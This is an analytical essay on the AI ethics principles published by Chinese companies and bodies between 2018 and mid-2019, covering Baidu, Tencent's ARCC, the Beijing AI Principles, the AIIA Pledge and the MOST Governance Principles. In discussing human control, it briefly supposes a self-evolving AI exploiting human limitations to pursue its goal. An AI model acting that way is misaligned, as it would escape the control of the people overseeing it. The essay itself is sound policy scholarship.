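# China's AI ethics principles, 2018 to mid-2019

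## The policy setting and the order of events

Between May 2018 and June 2019, Chinese organisations published five sets of principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, came first, with four principles in May 2018. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, followed the same year with a framework named ARCC, under which AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The other three texts came out within a four-week period in 2019. On 25 May, a group led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by the science ministry and the Beijing city government, released the fifteen Beijing AI Principles. On 31 May, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released a draft Joint Pledge on industry self-discipline for comment. On 17 June, an expert committee set up by the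 Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued eight Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI.

These texts are short lists of aims and duties, not laws. Companies, scientific societies and governments in many countries were publishing similar lists at the time. Together, the Chinese texts are an early public record of what Chinese firms and officials were willing to promise about safety, human control of AI, and long-term risk, meaning possible harm from future systems much more capable than those of 2019. Much of their vocabulary comes from a 2017 state plan.

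### The 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol at the board game Go. More than 280 million people in China watched the match live, according to *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020), and two government insiders later compared the shock to Sputnik. Until then Chinese planners had treated AI as one useful technology among many. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the first national strategy devoted to AI alone.

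The State Council set three deadlines, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. By 2020, China was to catch up with the leading countries, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan and the first ethical norms in some areas. By 2025, it was to make major breakthroughs in theory and have an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and "AI security assessment and control capabilities". By 2030, it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than one trillion yuan and a more complete body of law and ethics.

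Ethics had a subordinate place in the plan from the start. The State Council put it under a heading about laws and norms "that promote the development of AI". There it called for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing decisions and holding people accountable, an ethical framework for collaboration between humans and machines, and a code of conduct for those who design AI products. It also listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together. The State Council did not explain the phrase, which is perhaps the closest it came to the idea of machines turning away from human purposes. It named employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one, so "long-term" in a Chinese document of this period does not necessarily refer to superhuman machines.

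The State Council also wanted AI companies to practise self-discipline, the term the AIIA would use for its pledge two years later. In the same document, alongside its demand for ethical AI, it called for AI as a tool of state oversight. It wanted AI for what it called social governance, including systems able to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and so help maintain social stability.

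The plan obliged people to do less than its tone suggests. Roberts and colleagues describe it as a "wish list" with strong incentives attached. The central government names its goals, and local governments and private firms choose which of them to pursue. The government had picked Baidu as its national champion for self-driving vehicles and Tencent for medical imaging, a status that brings preference in contract bidding and easier access to finance. Both companies therefore had reasons to choose carefully, and a stake in AI when they wrote about its ethics.

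### The official groundwork

On 24 January 2018, six months after the plan, the Chinese Electronics Standards Institute (CESI) published the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*. CESI is a think tank under the industry ministry, according to a note in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. More than thirty academic and industry organisations helped draft the paper.

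The white paper starts from the worry that an AI system, once running, makes decisions without further instruction, with results its makers may fail to foresee. Nuclear technology needs heavy infrastructure that regulators can watch, whereas a skilled person can build AI products anywhere. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of excerpts, the white paper concluded that the design goals of AI must agree with "the interests, ethics, and morals of most humans", so that a system will still make relatively safe decisions in circumstances its designers never encountered. It asked that AI serve human welfare, that developers answer for what they build, and that companies accept reasonable review while keeping their trade secrets. It held that a user's consent is not enough to protect privacy. It also warned, frankly for a document from a state standards body, that government departments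 might misuse personal data.

The second white paper, on AI security, came in September 2018 from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's leading think tank on technology policy and the body that leads the AIIA. In the excerpts published as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the researchers divide risks within cyberspace into network, data, algorithm and information risks, and add two wider classes, risks to society (chiefly unemployment) and risks to national security. They asked for a personal information law, clearer liability, ethics research institutes, security standards and independent testing. They also wanted norms to constrain the goals of research, make AI more consistent with human values and "avoid an AI arms race between countries", a request that the American think tank CNAS (2019) singled out. They recommended AI for censorship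 and monitoring public opinion, and classed both as security applications.

On 31 October 2018, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, gave a lecture, and Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, gave a speech. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) is based on the state news agency's account, in which most of the speech concerns competition, industry and public services. Towards the end, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent the potential risks of AI, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also called for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws, institutions and moral principles based on that research.

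Such sessions send signals to lower officials, and this one was rare: the next Politburo session on AI did not come until April 2025, as CSET notes in its translation of the later account. Anyone in China who wanted to write AI principles after October 2018 could quote the general secretary in support. But the signal had little technical content. The State Council had used the same three adjectives in 2017, and Xi used them again in 2025, according to Beijing Review. Because the wording stayed the same through eight years of rapid change in AI, we cannot tell from it which dangers the speakers had in mind at any one time.

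In April 2019 the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group published the last piece of groundwork, a report on the ethical risks of AI. The group based its approach on the principle of humanity's fundamental interests and the principle of responsibility. Both also appear in a Chinese article of 19 April 2019 on the security challenges of AI, *“智能+”更应重视安全挑战*. Wang's *Reflecting on Chinese Artificial Intelligence and National Responsible Innovation* reports that the group's advisory panel included Tencent, Huawei, the online retailer JD and Siemens China. It also lists the foreign texts on which the group drew, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the draft Montréal Declaration and the ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE. So at least some Chinese drafters were consulting the international literature before the three texts of May and June 2019 appeared.

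### *Anquan*, "controllable" and general intelligence

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from attack or disorder), so English translators must choose between them. In CSET's translation of a later Chinese standards paper, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition*, the translator notes this problem and uses "security" wherever the choice is debatable.

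The opening of the Governance Principles (*新一代人工智能治理原则*) shows how translations of 安全 vary. The committee wrote that AI should be 安全可靠可控. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) has "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", while the official English version in China Daily has "safety, reliability and controllability". Translators also differed on Xi's sentence of October 2018, for which DigiChina chose "secure" and the news site DBW (2018) chose "safe". A count of the word "safety" in English versions of these documents therefore reflects the habits of translators as much as the concerns of drafters. Only the surrounding words can show which sense is meant. A drafter who goes on to mention reliability in unfamiliar conditions probably has accidents in mind, whereas the CAICT researchers mean public order when they go on to discuss censorship.

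"Controllable" (可控) also has several meanings. It can mean that a person can direct or stop a machine, which is the sense that matters most for AI safety. It can also mean that the state keeps a technology's development within bounds, as when the State Council wrote of holding AI development within a "secure and controllable" sphere. When the CAICT researchers asked for secure and controllable sensors, chips and algorithms, they meant that China should not depend on foreign suppliers, which is a separate matter from whether a person can stop the system.

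Two further terms concern the more distant future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A paper on China from the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, defines AGI partly by "autonomous consciousness", but a machine could match human performance at every mental task whether or not it was conscious. Both terms occur in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, whose preamble lists long-term planning alongside research, use and governance.

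Chinese officials had heard about AGI by then. The computer scientist Tan Tieniu explained it in a lecture to the standing committee of the national legislature, translated as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. He called human-level machine intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" of the field but thought it was a long way off, with research still at its starting phase. He also told the legislators about a "devil camp" that considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

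### The texts in order of date

The five Chinese texts appeared amid a run of foreign ones. The table includes four of these for comparison.

| Date | Text | Issuer | Legal status | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Participants in a conference in California | Voluntary statement | 23 |
| May 2018 | Baidu's principles | Baidu | Company statement | 4 |
| June 2018 | Google's AI principles | Google | Company policy | 7 objectives, 4 excluded uses |
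| 2018 | ARCC | Tencent | Company framework | 4 |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | Expert group of the European Commission | Non-binding guidelines | 4 principles, 7 requirements |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | Non-binding recommendation to governments | 5 principles, 5 recommendations |
| 25 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI, with universities and companies | Voluntary initiative | 15 |
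| 31 May 2019 | Joint Pledge | AIIA | Draft of a voluntary pledge, open for comment | 18 articles |
| 17 June 2019 | Governance Principles | Expert committee set up by MOST | Official guidance without the force of law | 8 |

The number of principles in a document is a poor guide to its substance, because one drafter may split into three what another states as a single principle. Queen Mary University of London's *Towards European AI Part II*, for instance, describes how the EU's expert group started from four ethical principles and turned them into seven working requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight.

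The documents differ in official standing more than the legal column suggests. *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (Arcesati, 2021), a study for the German research institute MERICS, ranks the Governance Principles as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. MOST's side of the government had created the committee behind them only a few months earlier, in February 2019, according to *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN. The Beijing AI Principles have lower standing. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) called them the first such declaration from China's public sector, but noted that they are not a central government document and so lack the leadership's full authority.

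The foreign texts explain some of the shared language, since the CAICT researchers knew of the Asilomar principles in 2018 and the 2019 ethical risks report also shows knowledge of them. The last group of Asilomar principles covers longer-term issues, including superintelligence, so a Chinese drafter who had read them and left those issues out probably did so deliberately. Governments were converging too. China is not an OECD member, but in June 2019 it signed the G20's non-binding AI principles, which derive from the OECD's, according to the web edition of Arcesati's MERICS study, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*.

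A speech by Xi or a company's chief executive is good evidence of the position the speaker wanted to take in public, but poor evidence of private belief. A joint text shows what its drafters could agree on, and its vaguest phrases may mark the points where they could not. A broad word like *anquan* (safety or security) is useful where they disagree, because an engineer worried about accidents and an official worried about disorder can both accept it. Evidence that any of the promises affected conduct has to come from outside the texts, such as a product that a company changed or gave up, or a regulator's rule that carries a penalty.

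## What Baidu and Tencent said

### Baidu's four principles

Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, presented four AI principles on 26 May 2018 at the big data expo in Guiyang, a government conference in the south-western province of Guizhou. OpenAI had published its charter nearly seven weeks before, and Google published its own principles twelve days later, according to a timeline by TechNode. Li went through all four again on 17 September, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. A transcript of that speech, in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, has them in his words, which in English run roughly as follows:

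1. The highest principle of AI is to be safe and controllable (安全可控).
2. The vision behind AI innovation is to give people more equal access to technological capability.
3. The value of AI lies in teaching people and helping them grow, rather than in replacing or surpassing them.
4. The ultimate ideal of AI is to bring humanity more freedom and possibilities.

Li called the first principle the highest, implying that safety should take priority when it conflicts with the other three. He did not describe such a conflict, say how Baidu would settle one, or specify which sense of *anquan* he meant. The only danger he discussed alongside the principles in Shanghai was the loss of privacy as data become easier to connect. He spent most of the speech urging companies to adopt AI quickly, and warned that those too slow to do so would go out of business.

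Li's third principle describes what AI is for. He said that its point is not to surpass people, which sounds like a statement about superintelligence, but he set no limit on how capable AI may become. He also cannot have been ruling out automation when he spoke of "replacing" people. A few sentences later he said he was not very worried about unemployment, because earlier technologies had also displaced workers and created new jobs, and he went on to promote driverless cars.

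On 26 March 2018, two months before Guiyang, Li told the China Development Forum in Beijing that Chinese consumers are often willing to let companies use some of their personal data in exchange for convenience. According to Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018), he added the condition that companies protect privacy, and called the security of user information the lifeline of every internet company. MERICS gives a blunter version, in which Li said that Chinese people are less sensitive about privacy, and reports intense opposition on social media.

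The qualifications make the remark milder than its reputation, but Baidu was badly placed to make it. Ranking Digital Rights' *2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018), which scores companies on free expression and privacy, ranked Baidu last among the internet and mobile firms because it had published almost nothing about its policies on either. Tencent did better on some of the same measures, so the index did not attribute Baidu's result to Chinese law and politics alone. Users can hardly agree to a trade when the company tells them so little about the terms. It is unclear whether the row had anything to do with the principles in May. None of the four mentions privacy, though Li would probably have included it if he had written them to calm his critics.

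### Baidu abroad and at home

In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had founded in 2016 to work out good practice for AI. Partnership on AI (2018) announced this on 16 October, although TechNode dates Baidu's entry four days earlier. The partnership said Baidu believed that developers must take measures to ensure the "safety and controllability" of AI, which is close to the wording of Li's first principle. It also cited a safety report on self-driving vehicles that Baidu had published in July. Baidu's AI leaders were to join the partnership's working groups, one of which dealt with safety-critical AI. Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought".

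Membership gave Baidu a place to discuss safety with foreign competitors, but the announcement lists no specific duty that Baidu took on by joining. The investment firm Federated Hermes began pressing Baidu on AI ethics in 2019. Its *Baidu* (2025) reports that in 2020 Baidu reaffirmed its participation and said it was working with partners on case studies about fairness and bias. That account does not mention safety-critical AI or follow the membership past 2020.

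On 10 March 2019, Li called for government-led "top-level design" and research on AI ethics in an address to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the national legislature, as reported in China Daily's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019). He said that China was a leader in AI research, but that its discussion of the ethics had only just started and had not produced a broad consensus. He wanted researchers to identify the principles and leading companies to take more responsibility for applying them, and he called for more exchange with other countries. He had announced four principles of his own ten months earlier, but evidently did not think a company's list was enough.

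### From Ma's questions to ARCC

Pony Ma, Tencent's founder and chief executive, spoke shortly before Li at the Shanghai conference in September 2018. Most of his speech was about industry and cooperation, but near the end he turned to the effects of AI on society. He said AI was still at an early stage and might become a "master key" that releases the potential of every earlier human tool. He also warned that criminals in China were already using AI to hide the spread of computer viruses and to target online fraud more precisely. Xu (2018) treated this warning as the main news of the speech in *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*.

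Ma then put four questions to people working in AI and said he hoped they would start others thinking. He did not present them as commitments by Tencent. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018), an English report from the time, also calls them questions.

According to the Tencent Research Institute's outline, Ma proposed the four terms, and Jason Si, a doctor of law who heads Tencent's policy research arm, "translated and elaborated" them as a framework called ARCC, pronounced like "ark". Si compared it to Noah's Ark, calling it an "ethical ark" to keep AI development healthy. He spoke about Tencent's approach on 3 December 2018 at a conference on internet law held by Peking and Stanford universities. TechNode described the speech as quite specific, but still too thin to convince a reasonable sceptic. In May 2019 Si explained the framework to foreign readers in *These rules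 could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, published by the World Economic Forum.

| Term | Ma's question, September 2018 | Si's requirement, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Available (可用) | Can as many people as possible use AI and share its benefits, without a technology gap? | AI should serve everyone, including poorer regions, the elderly and the disabled, and should be fair |
| Reliable (可靠) | Can AI repair its own flaws fast enough to be safe, stable and reliable? | AI should withstand cyberattacks and accidents, and protect privacy |
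| Comprehensible (可知) | Can algorithms become clear, transparent and explainable? | Companies should have to tell customers a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact |
| Controllable (可控) | How can we keep AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole? Must a specific person still answer for its decisions? | Human beings should always be in charge, and benefits should substantially outweigh risks |

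Si's example for "available" was Miying, Tencent's system for reading medical scans. He said it worked with radiologists in hundreds of hospitals and had identified hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases, which it passed on to specialists. Tencent was the national champion in medical imaging, so the example also advertised a flagship product. Si included fairness under "available" too. He said bad data had led a Microsoft chatbot to use vulgar language, and he asked developers to look for bias while designing a system.

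Si used self-driving cars as his example of "reliable". Tencent was developing a Level 3 system, which drives itself in some conditions but needs a person ready to take over. Its cars had driven more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before Tencent obtained a licence to test on public roads in Shenzhen. This is the most checkable statement in the article, but the distance is small. A single car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover a thousand kilometres in twenty hours. Si did not report how the cars performed or what result would have kept them off public roads.

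He also wrote that reliable AI should ensure "digital, physical and political security". He was a lawyer writing for a Western audience, and his list put the state's sense of *anquan* under the same heading as the engineer's. Tencent Research Institute's later slide deck, *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), replaces "political" with "social".

The "comprehensible" principle addresses the problem that even developers cannot follow what happens in the inner layers of a neural network. Si warned that it might take years to find the cause of a car accident involving an algorithm. He thought that regulators need detailed technical knowledge, while users need an explanation they can understand. The institute's outline adds that companies should consider intellectual property when deciding how much to disclose, which gives them considerable discretion. It also includes a right for people to challenge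 decisions that an AI system makes about them and relief for those it harms, neither of which appears in Ma's question.

### Human control and the fear of extinction

Si's fourth principle was that human beings must be in charge, "Always." He gave no product or test as an example, though he had for "available" and "reliable". Instead he turned to AGI, writing that the fear of such a system wiping out humanity is no reason to give up the better future that new technologies offer. He thought we should make sure that the benefits of AI substantially outweigh its potential risks, and take precautions against the risks we can foresee.

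Few people would object to weighing benefits against risks for most technologies, but the method works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or be compensated. Even a small chance of extinction might outweigh very large benefits. Si did not rule extinction out, but he did not say how he would count it. His limit to foreseeable risks is also awkward, because he had listed "unintended behaviours" and "lack of foresight" among the problems that AI was already causing.

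The institute's outline of ARCC goes further than the article. Under the heading "Precautionary principle", it calls on developers to ensure that any future AGI or "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) "serves the interests of humanity". Tencent's researchers therefore treated much more capable AI as a subject for company ethics, in a period when Baidu's four principles mentioned it at most indirectly. A precautionary principle usually means holding back until there is good evidence of safety, but the outline includes no such requirement. It also calls for benefits to outweigh "the controllable risks", which, read literally, excludes uncontrollable risks. This is probably loose English, though the phrase was still in the April 2020 slides.

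In practice, "controllable" required little that an outsider could check. Si did not say who should be able to stop a system, how quickly, or what test would show that people still had control of it. The outline tells developers to "define the boundary of AI application" but names no use that falls outside it, whereas Google had named four uses it would not pursue. Si's passage on control also left out Ma's question about who answers for an AI system's decisions. The 2020 slides returned to it with "Human takes responsibility for AI" but did not specify which human.

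### Tech for Good

Tencent's other contribution was a slogan, Tech for Good (科技向善). The project behind it was Si's, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong biography *Jason 个人信息* (2026). In March 2019, the month of Li's speech on ethics, Ma took Tech for Good to the national legislature, where he was a deputy. He proposed that the state draw up ethical norms for new technologies and that ministries write guidelines together with companies, scholars and the public. He also asked for safety standards for AI applications, official support for self-discipline (including ethics reviews), and a common global framework on AI ethics.

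On 6 May 2019, at a government-backed summit on "Digital China", Ma said he hoped that Tech for Good would become Tencent's vision and mission. According to the news site Huanqiu, he explained that technology can benefit humanity, that people should use it well and avoid misusing it, and that technology should solve the problems its own development brings. Tencent later adopted the slogan as part of its mission.

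The slogan is a weaker guide to AI safety than ARCC. "Misuse" covers bad users but not systems that fail when well-meaning people use them. The idea that technology should repair the damage it does is, if anything, a reason to build more of it. Ma had said something similar in Shanghai, where he proposed countering criminals who use AI with a Tencent security team that also uses it.

Tencent published a report on technology ethics in July 2019, and by April 2020 the institute's slides presented the report's ideas as a single scheme for "rebuilding trust in digital society". Its three parts are trust in technology, the happiness of individuals, and a sustainable society. ARCC belongs to the first and Tech for Good to the third. In the slides, AGI is both something that must serve humanity and, together with "multi-tasks", a next step for AI.

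### Whether the companies had published principles

MERICS dates Tencent's principles to 2018 and calls them the most detailed that any Chinese company had developed by 2021. Yet TechNode wrote in June 2019 that neither Baidu nor Tencent had published its principles. TechNode almost certainly knew of Si's article, because it had reprinted it on 13 May (Si, 2019) with a note that all the opinions were the author's own. The World Economic Forum had added a similar disclaimer.

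The two judgements are consistent if we distinguish a public explanation from a formal company document. By June 2019 Tencent's chief executive had asked four questions, and the head of its research institute had answered them at length in a speech and a signed article. In the same piece, TechNode called this the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles to come out of China. But TechNode knew of no text that Tencent had issued in its own name as rules for its staff. MERICS, writing in 2021, when the institute's slides were also available, counted all of this material as Tencent's principles.

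Baidu had even less in writing. Its four principles appeared only in Li's speeches until the company included them in its environmental, social and governance report for 2020. Federated Hermes kept asking for a proper set of AI principles until Baidu published one in August 2024, more than six years after Li's Guiyang speech.

Si claimed little legal weight for his ARCC framework. He placed it at the light end of a spectrum of rules that runs from social conventions and self-regulation, through standards and binding regulation, to criminal and international law. In the spring of 2019 both companies also supported the Beijing AI Principles, a text neither of them controlled, through the industry alliance AITISA.

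## The three joint documents of May and June 2019

Baidu and Tencent supported the Beijing AI Principles through an alliance called AITISA. Six days later the AIIA, a separate body that is easy to confuse with AITISA, published the Joint Pledge. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent belonged to both bodies. The group of authors was also small, and one scientist, Yi Zeng, helped to write two of the three texts that appeared in May and June 2019. We should therefore not count agreement among the texts as three independent opinions.

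### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng led the drafting. He was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he worked on AI modelled on the brain, and directed BAAI's research centre on AI ethics and governance, according to his profile at Tsinghua University. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications* names one other participant, Enmeng Lu. BAAI was only six months old. Beijing's science commission and the city's Haidian district government had set it up in November 2018, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). They had support from MOST, leading universities and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and the computer-vision firm Megvii.

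The list of endorsers published by Zeng's centre includes Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and AITISA. It names no individual company, though it ends in "etc." and may be incomplete. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) mentions an industrial league "involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent". TechNode lists the three companies as individual endorsers, which probably overstates their involvement, since a company's managers may not have approved, or even read, everything that its alliance signs.

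The Beijing AI Principles were released on 25 May. Xinhua reported on 26 May that the group had unveiled them the previous day, and Zeng's own centre gives the same date. TechNode, DigiChina and a reprint in a German data protection journal, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), date the release to 28 May. The reprint's opening sentence is almost identical to TechNode's, so the wrong date probably spread by copying.

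The principles were not binding. Zeng's group proposed them as "an initiative", and the text does not require endorsers to report, accept inspection or change a product. TechNode thought that MOST had very likely approved the text, since the ministry backs BAAI, but approval would not have made it binding. Zeng told Xinhua that the group wanted a dialogue with other countries, and BAAI published the text in both Chinese and English. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp (2019), who worked from the Chinese, noted some mistranslations in the English but no significant difference.

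### The Joint Pledge

The AIIA was large and had close ties to the state. By mid-2019 it had more than 250 ordinary members, more than 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs, according to DigiChina, which describes it as apparently "pseudo-official". Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Tsinghua University were among the vice-chairs. If the whole membership had signed, the Pledge would have covered much of China's AI industry.

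But the text of 31 May was only a draft. The AIIA took comments on it until 30 June, and DigiChina could not tell whether every member would sign a final version. No adopted text or list of signatories has come to light, so it is still unclear whether there ever was a final version. That does not prove that the AIIA dropped the project, but citing the Pledge as a commitment that Chinese companies made would be unjustified.

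Signing the Pledge would have changed little in law. Under Article 15, signatories promise to obey existing laws and regulations, which they already had to do. Under Article 16, they accept "society's supervision", but the AIIA provided no procedure for complaints. The AIIA kept the right to revise and interpret the Pledge (Article 18) but gave itself no power to punish members who broke it.

### The Governance Principles

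MOST's committee had seven members. Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, chaired it. The others, as DigiChina lists them, were Zeng, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, Zhou Bowen of JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii. Huang was also dean of BAAI, the institute behind the Beijing text, where Zeng had a post too. Zhou and Yin worked for companies whose products the principles would cover, though neither Baidu nor Tencent had a seat.

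In a short notice, the committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) said that the principles were a priority for the year and that members had collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted various parties. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. The science minister had announced in May that a draft was under way, so Zeng was probably working on both texts at about the same time.

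AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the text as enacted by the central government and also calls its principles "aspirational". Both descriptions fit. At a BAAI conference in October 2019, vice-minister Li Meng said the principles showed China's basic attitude to developing responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Officials therefore treated them as a national position. But the committee wrote only that all parties involved in AI development "should" (应) follow them, and set no penalty for those who do not.

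People sometimes attribute these eight principles to the wrong document. You On AI's *The Beijing AI Principles*, for example, dates the Beijing text correctly but lists the eight headings of the June text, from harmony and human-friendliness to agile governance. The Beijing text has fifteen principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. The mistake is easier to make in English, because the Chinese title of the Beijing text uses the word "consensus" (共识) and only the June text has "principles" (原则) in its title.

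### Symbiosis, racing and ethical reviews

The three texts share much of their content with each other and with similar lists from other countries. They call for AI to be fair, respect privacy and become more transparent, and for someone to answer for harm. They also oppose platform monopolies. That demand was more pointed coming from the AIIA, because several of China's largest platform companies were its vice-chairs.

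The phrase "optimizing symbiosis" is Zeng's most personal contribution. In the Beijing text, it is the philosophy with which people should jointly cope with AI's impact. Zeng had written the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles alone in 2018, and in his slides for *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* he presents "Harmonious AI" and "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" as one vision. He traces the idea to Confucian harmony, which he extends from the family and the state to relations between humans and AI. He distinguishes a human-centred outlook from one centred on ecology or the cosmos, and AI as a tool from AI as a partner.

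This is in tension with the first article of the Pledge, in which the AIIA committed itself to "human-centeredness". If AI is a tool, the main question is whether people keep control of it, but if it is a partner, people also have to ask what the two sides owe each other, and partnership is hard to reconcile with one side being able to switch the other off at will. Zeng's group did not settle the matter, since they also wrote that AI research should serve humanity. The committee adopted a milder phrase in June, "human-machine harmony" (人机和谐). Zeng told Liu that many companies were developing human-centric approaches, whereas China would like to promote harmony between humans and ecology.

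Zeng was interested in harmony but also took danger seriously. In later slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he treats risk prevention as the passive approach and symbiosis as the active one, but he also asks what would happen if an AI able to evolve by itself used human limitations to achieve its goal. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he discussed why safety should be the top priority.

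Zeng's group also called for cooperation across sectors, regions and countries to avoid a "malicious AI race". The CAICT researchers had warned in 2018 of an arms race between countries, but the new phrase is broader and vaguer. It could cover both military competition and companies that skip safety checks to reach the market first. The word "malicious" also allows for ordinary competition, which was national policy under the 2017 plan.

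Neither the AIIA nor the committee mentioned racing. The committee wanted an international framework for governing AI, but the Chinese text makes full respect for each country's own principles and practices a precondition (前提). Both English versions soften this to "with full respect".

The AIIA's Pledge was more practical. Under Article 10, signatories would carry out ethical reviews, which Pony Ma of Tencent had proposed to the legislature in March. Under Article 11, they would help write standards that make principles such as controllability and privacy easier to measure, and build the capacity to assess them. The reviews depend on such standards, because reviewers with nothing to measure can only offer opinions. The AIIA did not say who should conduct a review or whether the reviewers could stop a product. It also suggested new forms of insurance (Article 8) to spread the social risks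 of AI.

### Human control

Article 5 of the Pledge is the strongest safety clause in the three texts. Signatories would ensure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of a "loss of system control". This gives "controllable" a definite meaning that a product can fail to meet. A trading program that acts faster than its operators can follow would probably fail, as would a vehicle that people have no way to override.

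The AIIA did not define "promptly" or say who should take over. Article 5 also works only if the supervisor notices the problem in time and can still intervene. That was a fair assumption for most products in 2019, but it is much less safe for a system more capable than its supervisor.

In the corresponding principle of the Beijing text, "Control Risks", Zeng's group asked for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. Robustness means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The English version handles the two meanings of *anquan* (safety and security) better than most. It refers to the security of data, the safety and security of the AI system itself, and the safety of the environment around it, so the drafters clearly had accidents in mind as well as attacks.

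The Beijing AI Principles do not explain "controllability" or require that a person be able to step in. A developer could satisfy the principle on controllability by making a system slightly more controllable each year, however little control there was to begin with. The provision closest to such a requirement is a principle on informed consent, which calls for ways to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens. It is meant to protect users' rights and does not cover a bystander whom the system puts in danger.

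Under the committee's fifth principle, AI systems should "gradually" (逐步) become open to audit, supervision and tracing. The word accurately reflects the state of the technology, but it also means that a company can release a system that nobody can yet audit without breaching the principle. The official English version, on the website of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, omits the adverb and calls for systems that are "easier to audit and monitor".

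The same principle calls for a capacity for 安全评估和管控, which DigiChina translates as "security assessment and management" and the official English version as "safety assessment and control". Neither version specifies who would do the assessing. The State Council's 2017 plan had already set nearly the same goal for 2025, so the committee was largely repeating existing policy.

The clearest commitment to human control was therefore in a draft that perhaps nobody signed, and the commitment in the most official text was weaker. The committee went further in September 2021, when it issued ethical norms to add detail to the Governance Principles. These norms require that AI always remain under human control and give people the right to halt an AI system at any time (随时中止), a right that is not in the June 2019 text.

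### AGI and "more advanced" AI

All three groups wrote something about the future of AI, in different terms.

| | Beijing AI Principles | Joint Pledge | Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future systems | Augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | None specified | "More advanced AI" in the future (未来更高级人工智能) |
| Danger | "Potential risks" | AI "weakening and replacing humanity's position"; "potential risks" of AI development | "Potential risks" (潜在风险) |
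| Action | Encourage continuous research; consider "strategic designs" | Prevent the replacement; strengthen research on risks | Keep researching and anticipating the risks |
| Aim | AI that always benefits society and nature | Human-centred development | AI that always develops in a direction that benefits humanity |

Zeng's group was the most specific about which systems it meant. Jason Si of Tencent had discussed AGI earlier in May in an article under his own name, but two leading universities and an industry alliance endorsed the group's text, which names AGI and superintelligence as subjects for research on risk. The text also lists "augmented intelligence", an unexpected inclusion because the term usually means technology that extends human abilities. In his slides, Zeng classes all three as superintelligent, conscious beings, which could arise from machines becoming more like humans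 or humans becoming more like machines. The wording is weak, because research only "should be encouraged" and strategic designs only "should be considered". A laboratory could therefore comply by considering a design and then rejecting it.

The AIIA's phrase about humanity's position is the most dramatic in the three texts, and it is hard to interpret. It appears in Article 1 beside freedom and dignity, which suggests a broad worry about people losing their standing or authority to machines. It could also refer to jobs, though the AIIA deals with workers separately, in an article on retraining. Article 1 does not tie the phrase to AGI or to any particular kind of system. The commitment to research comes in Article 14, which is mainly about keeping the Pledge up to date.

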